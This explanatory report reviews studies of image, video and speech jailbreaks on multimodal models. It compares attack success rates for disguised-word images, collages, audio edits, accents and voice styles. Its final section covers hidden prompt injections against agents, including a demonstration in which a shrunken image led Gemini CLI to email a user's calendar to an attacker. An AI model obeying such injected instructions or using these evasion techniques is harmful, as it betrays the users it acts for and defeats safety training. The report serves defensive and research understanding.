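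The similar fall in refusals is consistent with a missed boundary, but a separate filter could also explain it, if the filter recognises harmful typed text more reliably than harmful pictures. Refusals would then fall when the harmful words moved into an image, whatever happened inside the main model. The tests also covered smaller commercial models from before the leading releases of late 2026.

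The problem may extend beyond models with an image encoder added late. Li and colleagues tested four models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, and refusal still depended more on text than on images in all four. But the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. To find out whether the same boundary exists in a leading commercial model, its developer would have to repeat the steering experiment on it or give outside researchers enough access to do so.

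## How often do image-based jailbreaks succeed on recent models?

Success rates range from zero to more than 95%, depending on the model and the attack. In the most carefully controlled experiment, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 1% of typed requests, 28% of requests made with one kind of attack picture, and 81% of requests made with pictures of disguised words. The disguised-word attack almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks work better as text than as images.

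### Four kinds of attack

| Kind | How it works | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a picture | The picture contains the request as writing, sometimes disguised | A service that accepts images |
| Split meaning | The typed text looks harmless until the model combines it with the picture | A service that accepts images |
| Computed pixel changes | A program adjusts the pixels until a model gives harmful answers | The weights of the target or of a substitute model |
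| Sequences | Several images or video frames carry the request | A service that accepts several images or video |

The categories can overlap, since a video may consist of pictures of words. Only the pixel attack requires access to a model's weights, so an ordinary customer of a commercial service can try the others.

### What the attack picture adds

The best evidence on image-based jailbreaks comes from *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud et al., October 2026), which tested five models on 313 harmful requests using four published families of attack. The models were GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and three small open-weight models.

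Chen and colleagues checked whether any picture would have the same effect. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4 of the 313 requests (1.3%) without a picture, and to none with a harmless, unrelated picture attached. With a collage that scattered parts of the request among other pictures, it answered 89 (28.4%). The presence of an image alone therefore can't explain the increase. The results were similar on the other models, except for GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

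The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with one try per request. The researchers tested two versions of the disguised-words attack.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words in a picture | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| Disguised words, version A | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 | 78 |
| Disguised words, version B | 83 | 0 | 41 | 95 | 39 |
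| Collage | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| Invented visual context | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

GPT-4o resisted every request written plainly in a picture but answered about four-fifths of those in disguised writing. Mismatched generalization would predict this, because the model could evidently read the disguised requests but didn't refuse most of them. Version B worked much less well than version A on Qwen and GLM, possibly because those models had trouble reading it, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

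Disguised words almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the collage worked about as often as it did on GPT-4o. A tester who tried only disguised words would have greatly overestimated the model's safety. The experiment doesn't show why the disguised words failed. The model may have refused the requests or misread them, or a provider filter may have blocked them.

Success also varied with the type of harm. On GPT-4o, both versions of the disguised-words attack succeeded on 62% of requests for sexual content, well below their overall rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that an additional filter may cover that category. Their judge model agreed with human labels 80% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

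### Which property of the picture matters?

The paper that introduced the collage attack argued that visual complexity distracts a model from checking for harm. The paper on the invented-context attack instead emphasised the picture's connection to the request. Comparing the two attacks can't show which factor matters more, because their pictures differ in many ways at once.

Chen and colleagues changed the pictures in steps. They measured how much fine detail each picture contained, how many tiles it had, whether the tiles were photographs or generated images, and how closely they related to the request. They attributed a change in success to a property only if no other measured property had changed.

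Most of their comparisons failed this test. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack succeeded 19% of the time when the collage's distracting tiles contained random noise, 24% when they contained unrelated photographs, and 29% when they contained generated scenes related to the request. The related scenes also differed from the photographs in their detail and origin, so the researchers couldn't conclude that relatedness caused the increase from 24% to 29%.

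In another comparison, adding tiles seemed to raise success on Gemma by 46 percentage points. But the text of the request wasn't visible in the collage with the fewest tiles, which could explain its low success rate. When the researchers kept the request visible and used one, three or nine distinct distracting pictures, the success rates on Gemma were 46%, 46% and 45%. This is evidence against the distraction theory, but the experiment tested the variety of the pictures rather than the number of tiles, which could still matter.

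To isolate the effect of using images related to the request, Chen and colleagues reassigned the scenes generated for each request to other requests. This kept the level of detail, the number of tiles and the source of the images the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate fell by 12 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 17).

None of the other four models showed a significant change. The experiment could miss effects smaller than about 6 to 10 points, so relatedness may still have a small effect on those models. The result for Qwen has two possible explanations. Related scenes may help an attack, or the reassigned scenes may have made the model more cautious because they still showed something harmful. Generated scenes of harmless subjects would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't test any.

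Some independent evidence suggests that an image's content matters. In their 2026 work on shifts in models' internal states, Wei and colleagues covered harmful images with different amounts of noise and concluded that images showing more of the harmful content cause more jailbreaks. They also link jailbreak success to how closely an image matches the text.

How the researchers drew the collage mattered more than relatedness did. Two versions with different padding and borders succeeded 60% and 41% of the time on Gemma. The comparison used only one try per request, but the 19-point gap suggests that two teams testing nominally the same attack could get quite different results.

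### Are images more effective than text?

Azulay and colleagues' coded attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked much better as images than as text. Within five tries, the image version succeeded in 40.9% of cases and the text version in 10.7%. On a single try, the image version was still more than three times as successful.

Azulay and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that the model refused the text version 89% of the time. That overstates the refusal rate, because the 89% also includes partial answers and cases where the model misunderstood the request.

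The paper also reports image and text results for other attacks and models. Counting repeated tries, text attacks succeeded more often in 12 of the 23 comparisons, including three of the four on GPT-5.2. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two image attacks succeeded 45.6% and 48.6% of the time, while their text counterpart succeeded 19.0% of the time. The results therefore don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text.

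Azulay and colleagues also tried older image attacks on these models. With one try, plain words in a picture succeeded in 33.0% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.0% on GPT-5.2. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1%. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the gap between the Claude models may not be exact, but it suggests that results for one Claude model may not apply to another.

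Because models misread some of the pictures, Azulay and colleagues warn that image attacks could become more effective as visual reasoning improves.

In a simpler experiment, Derner and Batistič (2025, *Beyond Words*) sent harmful requests to three models in seven languages, either as typed text or as a plain picture of the same text. They drew three samples of 140 requests and averaged the results. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for two of the languages.

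| Model | English text | English picture | Slovenian text | Slovenian picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 | 4 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 29 |

In English, adding the picture barely changed the attack's success rate on two models and lowered it on Llama. In Slovenian, it raised the rate by 17 to 20 percentage points on all three. The largest increase was on GPT-4.1-mini in Valencian, from 1% to 32%. An English-only test would have missed most of this weakness, which Derner and Batistič suggest arises because models have seen less training data in Slovenian and Valencian.

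The requests were translated by machine and only a sample was checked, so awkward wording may have affected the results. But the text and image versions used the same translation, so a bad translation alone can't explain why the image version succeeded more often. Translation errors could still affect the comparison if they are harder to interpret in an image.

Combining attacks didn't always make them more successful. When Derner and Batistič added a well-known text jailbreak to the Valencian pictures, the success rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 32% to 21%. They suspect that the extra text sometimes triggers the model's safety training.

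### Does video make the attack stronger?

Wang, He and colleagues, in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, compared still images with four-frame videos. On 160 harmful requests, their strongest video attack succeeded 33.8% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano and 30.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best still-image attacks reached 22.5% and 15.0%.

In that comparison, the video differed from the image in more than format, because the wording of the request also varied from frame to frame. In a cleaner test, the video was a single image repeated. For images of plain words, switching to video raised the success rate from 22.5% to 28.1% on GPT-4.1-nano, a difference of nine requests, but only from 14.4% to 15.6% on Gemini.

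Repeating other kinds of picture often weakened the attack. On Gemini, the best still-image attack's success rate fell from 15.0% to 8.8% when its picture became a video. The strongest video attack's advantage may therefore come mostly from its varied wording. The researchers argue that varied frames also make the model's internal states for a harmful video more like those for a safe one. Sending the same frames as separate still images would show how much the video format contributes.

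### Do computed images work on other models?

Much of the older work, from 2023 and 2024, studied pixel changes computed to jailbreak a model. Researchers had already shown that text strings computed on open models could jailbreak commercial ones. If images transferred in the same way, a single picture might jailbreak a commercial service for many requests.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the models they were optimized against but almost never worked on others, even those that shared an image encoder or language model. Optimizing one image against eight models at once helped only if those models were very similar to the target.

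The exceptions involved near copies, which had the same starting point and overlapping training data. An image computed on one model partly worked on the other, raising a judge model's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. An image computed on eight near copies did almost as well on the target as a direct attack, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near copies of a commercial model.

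Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. Two models can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. Suppose a simple model calculates its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the internal vector for input x, and w is a fixed set of weights. A second model produces identical outputs but uses a rotated version of the internal vectors. If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change equally. If the attacker adds a change δ to the internal vector, the outputs change by different amounts:

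change in the first model = w · δ

change in the second model = w · (Qδ)

where Q is the rotation that relates the two models. Take w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0). The first output changes by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ becomes (0, 1), and the second output doesn't change at all.

Real vectors contain many more numbers, which makes a chance match less likely. For a random rotation and a vector of H numbers, the average size of the effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

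Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts like a change to the internal vector in a language model with an added image encoder. Text is the input that such models share. In their experiments, text attacks computed on two vision-language models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some other models but failed completely on others. Image attacks transferred between models only when the models represented images in very similar ways.

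The argument fits these results, but a random rotation is an extreme assumption. Models trained on similar pictures may learn to recognise some of the same features, and an attack that uses those features could transfer between them.

Later work suggests that a jailbreak image computed on one model can transfer to others. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues computed an image on one small open model while requiring it to keep working after changes in position, angle and size. The image contained visible shapes resembling letters, whereas earlier attacks made faint pixel changes. Cui and colleagues think it transferred better because many models learn to recognise text and similar patterns.

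On four other open models, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on average with the image, but only 41% with the accompanying text alone. It transferred less well to three small commercial models, as the table of success rates (in per cent) shows.

| Model | No attack | With the computed image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 16 |
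| Average | 20 | 32 |

The researchers left out the most harmful requests when they tested the commercial models, so these rates don't show how well the attack would work for those requests. The percentages also appear to come from about 50 requests per model, so the ten-point rise on Claude would be only five extra successes. The researchers don't report testing the commercial models with the accompanying text alone.

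These results weaken the 2024 conclusion but don't overturn it. Cui and colleagues found that an older computed image lowered average success on the same commercial models from 20% to 11%. Wang and colleagues found that such an image succeeded only 1.3% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano and 0.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as an ordinary picture. For an attacker without access to the target model's weights, disguised words or split meanings have produced much higher success rates than computed images.

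### What OpenAI tests before release

None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. Developers test their own models before release, but a test that uses harmful requests with images doesn't necessarily measure resistance to image jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company's account of the model's abilities and safety tests, reports how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

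OpenAI doesn't describe this as a test against attackers who redesign a picture after each refusal. It covers determined attackers in separate jailbreak tests. One uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. In another test, the attacker adjusts its approach over several turns based on the model's replies. Astra improved on both, but the descriptions of these tests don't mention images. The card therefore doesn't show how often an adaptive image attack would succeed.

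OpenAI also ran the jailbreak tests without the product's other safeguards, so an ordinary user might succeed less often.

OpenAI introduced the image test with ChatGPT agent and used it again for GPT-5.2. Reusing a test makes releases easier to compare, but a fixed test can miss newer attacks. Azulay and colleagues tried their four image attacks on GPT-5.2 and had success rates between 8.2% and 14.4% with repeated tries. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also found that models with strong results on standard benchmarks became much less safe under attack, both with text alone and with images.

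Resistance can also decline between releases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI observed these newer models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in general. OpenAI partly corrected the problem by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. Astra's September results therefore can't replace a new test of its successor.

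## What changes when the input is speech, and does the speaker's accent matter?

Speech gives an attacker more to manipulate than text does, because a model that takes in sound directly can react to accent, tone and noise as well as words. But in the largest test, most models answered harmful requests about as often when spoken as when typed, and an ordinary regional accent made little difference on average. Distorted recordings, unusual synthetic voices and repeated attempts had much larger effects.

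### Two ways to handle speech

A voice assistant can use a speech recogniser to turn speech into text, then pass the transcript to a language model. An audio-language model takes the sound without a transcript. For a recording a, the two designs are:

transcribed: answer = g(T(R(a)))

direct: answer = g([T(text), C(E(a))])

R is the recogniser, E a sound encoder, C the connector, T the step that turns words into vectors, and g the language model.

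A transcribing system gives its language model only the transcript, so an angry tone or a Nigerian accent can affect the answer only by changing the transcribed words. A direct system gives the model vectors from an audio encoder, which can also carry the speaker's accent, apparent age and mood, as well as background noise and small changes to the signal. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes the main risk as attackers using these features to get past safety filters designed for text.

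Speech recognisers may also mishear some speakers more often than others. *AHELM* (2025), a Stanford-led test of 14 audio-language models and three dedicated transcription systems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcription accuracy differed significantly between male and female speakers. Most of the other models showed no such difference. The dedicated systems transcribed speech better than the audio-language models and handled noise better.

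*AHELM* also allows a rough comparison of the two designs on a set of spoken jailbreaks. GPT-4o refused 98.9% of them when given transcripts, and its audio versions refused 97.8% to 99.4%, so taking in sound directly doesn't have to weaken refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53.3%, but the test had no transcribing version of Gemini, so it's unclear whether audio input caused the lower rate.

### The same requests, typed and spoken

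In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 audio-language models with eight attacks and five defences, using 245,355 recordings. They started from 246 harmful requests in English, which a speech synthesiser read aloud in a US accent. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 180.

Without any attack, the average success rate was 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones. Two models account for the whole increase. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, and VITA-1.0's from 12.6% to 41.5%. Across the other ten models, the average was lower for speech (15.8%) than for text (18.2%).

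That lower average comes mostly from SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which understand speech poorly. The other eight models averaged 12.1% for text and 13.7% for speech. GPT-4o-Audio's rate rose from 0.8% for text to 3.3% for speech, or from about two successes to eight. Most of these models lost little of their safety training when requests were spoken, though some models clearly lose much of it.

### What the attacks add

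The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. Several attacks count as successful if any one of many versions works.

| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Harmful examples before the request | 15.6 | 42.3 |
| Nested fiction | 36.8 | 21.8 |
| A known jailbreak template | 33.2 | 22.8 |
| Persuasive rewording, 40 versions | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| Request split between text and sound | – | 45.4 |
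| Simple edits to the sound, 18 versions | – | 54.2 |
| Combined edits to the sound, 600 versions | – | 88.9 |
| Automated rewriting, up to 30 rounds | – | 96.2 |

In the version of the automated rewriting that produced the 96.2% figure, GPT-4o reworded the request and a synthesiser read the result aloud. The attack mainly exploits wording, although Peng and colleagues classify it as an audio attack and cite it as evidence that models are vulnerable to manipulated sound. The researchers don't report trying the same rewrites as text.

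The edits to the sound are a better test of what speech adds, because they change features such as speed, pitch and background noise without changing the words. On GPT-4o-Audio, simple edits raised the attack success rate from 3.3% to 5.7%, while combined edits raised it to 65.4%.

The success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If all 600 were independent and equally likely to succeed, a chance of about 0.18% per try would produce a 65.4% success rate. The tries aren't independent, but the calculation shows that an attack can succeed on most requests even if a single edited recording almost never works. Across the 12 models, an attack with combined edits needed an average of 58 tries.

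Peng and colleagues consider attacks with success rates above 60% impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds. That delay might stop an attacker who is talking to a device in real time, but one working through a program could easily wait two minutes.

### How the model encodes sound

Most of the open-weight models in JALMBench use continuous encoding. The sound encoder produces vectors that can take any value, and the connector passes them to the language model. Three models use tokens instead. They cut the sound into short slices and replace each slice with the closest entry from a fixed list:

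k = the value of j that minimises ‖E(slice) − cⱼ‖

Here cⱼ is entry j on the list. The language model receives k as a token, much as it receives a word. A small change to the sound is lost if the closest entry stays the same, but continuous encoding can preserve that change.

Peng and colleagues conclude that text safety training carries over to speech more reliably in models that convert speech to tokens, especially if developers train them on mixed sequences of text and sound. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, where attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time with text and 19.5% with speech. They contrast it with LLaMA-Omni, which encodes speech continuously. In plots of LLaMA-Omni's internal states, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single cluster when spoken.

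The evidence for a general rule is weak. Another table in the paper gives GLM-4-Voice's plain-speech rate as 26.4%, which would make its gap 7.7 points. Five of the seven open-weight models with continuous encoding also had almost no gap, averaging 14.6% for text and 16.2% for speech.

LLaMA-Omni, DiVA and Qwen2-Audio use the same sound encoder, but spoken attacks succeeded against them 58.9%, 7.7% and 7.3% of the time, respectively. How developers train the combined model probably affects these rates more than the encoding does. DiVA's developers used distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's responses. If those responses include refusals, the new model could learn to refuse spoken requests too.

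### Does a second benchmark agree?

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, created another benchmark, AJailBench, from 1,495 jailbreaks. They had synthetic voices with four English accents read typed jailbreaks aloud. For four models, they also tested the typed versions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model classed as policy violations.

| Model | Typed | Spoken |
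|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-Omni was again the exception, as the only one of the four models that did worse with speech. This supports the conclusion that the weakness is specific to certain models. The lower rates on the other three don't prove that speech is safer, because some of the jailbreaks contained garbled words that the synthesiser spelled out, which may have been harder for the models to process.

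Song and colleagues also searched for small changes to the audio that would reduce refusals while keeping the speech intelligible to people. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose on all five models they tested, including from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini and from 23.5% to 31.4% on GPT-4o. The researchers call this a significant loss of safety.

But policy violations fell on all five models, from 77.3% to 75.3% on Gemini and from 35.0% to 24.9% on GPT-4o. The judge model's separate harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose on four of the five, but only Gemini's rose much, from 3.08 to 3.43. The answers became less relevant to the requests on every model. The search favoured any reply that didn't resemble a refusal, so it could select changes that merely confused the model and produced answers useless to an attacker.

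### Accents

A voice can suggest an identity that the user never states. An attacker can choose a synthetic voice as easily as a written biography, but ordinary users can't easily change their accents to avoid worse treatment.

In JALMBench, the average attack success rate was 22.1% for US and British accents, 23.8% for Australian and 24.5% for Indian. JALMBench states in its introduction that non-US accents tend to raise the rate, but its results section describes the effect as minimal, which fits these figures better.

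Accent makes a large difference on a few models, though the averages don't show it. A British accent halved SALMONN's rate, from 38.6% to 19.1%, while each of the three non-US accents raised Spirit LM's rate from 27.2% to about 40%. GPT-4o-Audio's rate stayed between 3.3% and 3.7%. An attacker would therefore have to find out which accent, if any, helps on a particular model.

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) reports a much larger effect, but it depends on how the accents were produced. With synthetic voices trained on accented English, from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore, attacks succeeded 2.54% of the time on average across five models, compared with 2.02% for a US voice. With voices trained on another language and made to read English, the average was 11.42%, and the highest rate was 19.33%, for Japanese.

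*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeed more often in non-native accents than in native ones. This result is better evidence about misused synthetic voices than about people's accents, because a Japanese synthetic voice reading English may sound quite unlike a Japanese person speaking English.

The paper's most striking result came from a model called MERaLiON, where adding reverberation to a Kenyan-accented voice raised the attack success rate from 4.0% to 61.25%. The same reverberation raised the rate for a US voice from 4.9% to 44.0%, so most of the increase came from the reverberation rather than the accent.

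Changing the language can matter more than changing the accent. In Roh and colleagues' test, attacks in German succeeded 12.31% of the time when spoken and 3.92% when written, but there was no such gap in English. Derner and Batistič found a similar pattern with images: using a picture of the text instead of the text itself made much more difference in Slovenian than in English.

JALMBench seems to contradict this, because its average success rate was lower in all nine other languages than in English. But both studies tested Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, and in both, attacks in German speech succeeded more often than attacks in English speech on each model. So the studies disagree at least partly because they tested different sets of models. Peng and colleagues suspect that the averages were lower because the models had limited training in other languages.

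An attacker who can tamper with training data may be able to turn a speaker's accent into a backdoor trigger. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* cites experiments in which accent and emotion worked as triggers even when researchers had poisoned only a small share of the data.

### Age, sex and emotion

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the apparent age, sex and emotion of synthetic speakers. On four open-weight models, with the words unchanged, attacks in elderly voices succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than attacks in children's voices. Attacks in male voices succeeded 8.3 points more often than those in female voices, and an emotional tone raised the success rate by an average of 9.1 points over plain speech.

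In StyleBreak, Li and colleagues suggest that the models are more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices. But they didn't vary pitch separately, and each synthetic voice imitated a recording of a real speaker. Those recordings may also have differed in noise and sound quality. In JALMBench, attacks using male and female voices had almost identical average success rates, 23.5% and 23.4%, with no difference on Qwen2-Audio, which both studies tested. The sex effect in StyleBreak may therefore come from the particular voices used.

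The full StyleBreak attack also rewrites the request in emotional language, so its total success rate overstates the effect of the voice. The table separates the steps and gives attack success rates in per cent, with up to three tries.

| Version of the request | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Typed and reworded | 8.9 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
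| Spoken | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Spoken and reworded | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Reworded, with random voice styles | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Reworded, with styles chosen for each request | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

Rewording the requests added an average of 7.6 points over plain speech, and random voice styles added another 7.1. Choosing the style for each request added 7.7 more, but that choice affected the emotional wording as well as the voice. Sound therefore contributes to the attack, but wording contributes at least as much.

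A more tightly controlled experiment found smaller emotional effects on the two models it shared with StyleBreak. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the words and the speaker the same across six emotions. They used a recording only if at least three people agreed on its emotion and intensity. Depending on the emotion, Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers 1.2% to 2.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.1% to 0.4% of the time. StyleBreak's average effect was larger in large part because it included Ultravox, a model especially sensitive to emotional tone that Feng and colleagues didn't test.

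Among the ten models Feng and colleagues tested, a small version of SALMONN had the largest gap between the safest and least safe emotion, at 12.5 points. No emotion was the most dangerous on every model. They also report that moderate emotion often poses the greatest risk, which was true for five of the ten models when each was tested with the emotion that had produced the most unsafe answers.

Their results also show why counting refusal phrases is a poor way to measure safety for speech inputs. When requests to the small SALMONN model changed from text to speech, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 20% to 87%, but the share that a judge model classified as unsafe rose only from 24% to 28%.

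### Why might a voice change the answer?

Roh and colleagues generally found that attacks succeed more often on recordings that are harder to transcribe, as expected if misheard words are the cause. On accented English, echo produced about 13 word errors per 100 words and raised attack success by 8 points, while two kinds of reverberation produced more than 70 errors and raised it by 26 and 30 points. But another kind of reverberation raised success the most, by 33 points, with only 33 errors per 100 words, so mishearing probably isn't the whole explanation.

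It's also unclear how useful the answers to such distorted requests were. Human reviewers checked the judge model only on responses to speech with the milder echo effect. In AJailBench, changes to the sound made answers less relevant to the requests, and the same may have happened in some of the reverberation results.

Weaker safety training would instead leave a gap even when the model recognized every word correctly. This plausibly explains LLaMA-Omni's failure on ordinary speech. There is much less evidence that it explains accent effects, because voices trained on accented English did only slightly better than a US voice in Roh and colleagues' test.

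Synthetic speech can also contain unnatural sounds that affect the model, though this doesn't seem to be a problem with ordinary synthetic voices. In JALMBench, attacks recorded by six people succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, and attacks voiced by four speech synthesisers succeeded between 21.9% and 22.8% of the time. But the largest accent effects came from synthetic voices reading a language they weren't trained on. Mispronounced words, unnatural sounds or both could be responsible.

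Researchers could separate these explanations by recording real speakers with different accents and giving the same language model either the audio or a speech recogniser's transcript. An effect that remained with the transcript would suggest that misheard words were the cause, while one that appeared only with the audio, on recordings the model could transcribe perfectly, would suggest that the voice itself was. Peng and colleagues recorded six Chinese, Indian and white American speakers but published only the average across all six, so their results can't show whether accent mattered.

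### Commercial voice models

The commercial models in these tests were mostly less sensitive to voice than the open-weight ones. In Feng and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to 1.4% of typed requests and 2.8% to 4.8% of spoken ones, depending on the emotion in the voice. The StyleBreak attack was more effective, raising success on GPT-4o by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which other attack it was combined with. It used voice styles selected on Qwen2-Audio, and the gains include the effect of rewording as well as voice.

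These are older models, and the results don't measure the risk from a voice assistant in use in late 2026. A finished product may add its own speech recogniser, output filters or limits on repeated requests. Request limits could matter more than the choice of voice, since the attack with combined edits often needed dozens of tries.

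## How can images and sound give hidden instructions to AI agents?

An attacker can place instructions in a web page, picture or sign that an agent will see, and the agent may follow them as though its user had written them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, success rates ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the agent and on how well the instructions fitted its task. Researchers have also made the attack work on deployed products. There is much less evidence about attacks that use sound.

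An AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as clicking a button or sending an email. The victim of the prompt injection is a user who made an ordinary request, as in the example of the recruiter and the doctored CV.

Safety training gives limited protection against commands hidden in images or sound, because the commands may be harmless in themselves. Users often ask agents to copy files and send emails. Sending a person's calendar to a stranger is harmful because the owner didn't ask for it, so the model has to judge where an instruction came from as well as its content.

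### From seeing to acting

A computer-using agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, and the model reads it together with the user's task and a record of earlier steps. The model then writes out the next action. A program called a parser turns this text into a click, a keystroke or a command, the computer carries it out, and the agent takes another screenshot. In symbols:

output = M(task, history, screenshot)

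action = P(output)

new state = S(old state, action)

Here M is the model, P is the parser and S is the computer's response. An attacker who controls part of the screenshot can change the model's output, but this does damage only if the parser accepts the output and the computer can carry it out.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack survives each step. They computed images that contained no readable instructions but would make five small open-weight models write an attacker's command. They put the images on their own web pages and gave the agents harmless tasks that led to those pages. The table shows the results in per cent, with 120 cases per model.

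| Model | Command in output | Accepted as an action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS would have ranked as the most vulnerable of the five agents in a test that checked only their output, but the attack never achieved its goal on that agent's computer. It failed because the agent clicked in the wrong places and repeated itself, so a more capable version might be less safe.

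The paper describes the first column as an offline measurement in some passages and as part of the live test in others. If it was offline, part of the drop between the first and second columns came from switching from stored screenshots to live pages.

Conditions also favoured the attack. Liu and colleagues computed each image on the model they then attacked, which requires access to that model's weights. Every harmless task already involved opening a terminal, the window in which the agent types commands. The image also had to be in exactly the right place. In a separate check, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 tries at its original position and in none of 96 tries at nearby positions.

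In one successful attack, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the software its user had asked for. A user who checked only that the software was installed would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that can only describe a page can mislead its user. An agent with a terminal can delete files or copy the keys that give access to other computers, and one in a browser can use the accounts the user is signed in to. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent acting with the user's logins can carry information from one site to another.

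### Demonstrations on products in use

Many AI services shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits showed that a picture can look harmless at full size but show written instructions after the service shrinks it.

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links different applications. After the user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, the assistant sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask for confirmation because the Zapier connection approved every action automatically by default. If confirmation had been required, the user could have refused.

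Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions to work in Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model a smaller version, so even a careful user couldn't have seen the instructions. In its post, Trail of Bits doesn't report any vendor response or say whether anyone fixed the problem.

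In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser company Brave, described a similar attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet's assistant can answer questions about a user's screenshots. The researchers put text on a web page that was too faint for a person to notice. When the user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant read the text and followed its instructions, using its browser tools for the attacker.

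Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell how Comet extracted the words. If a separate text recogniser did it, the language model received ordinary text, and the weakness lay in how the browser combined that text with the user's question.

They also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden text to some extent but followed visible instructions on web pages. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough to trigger the attack, because the browser sent the page's content to its model even if the user hadn't asked for a summary.

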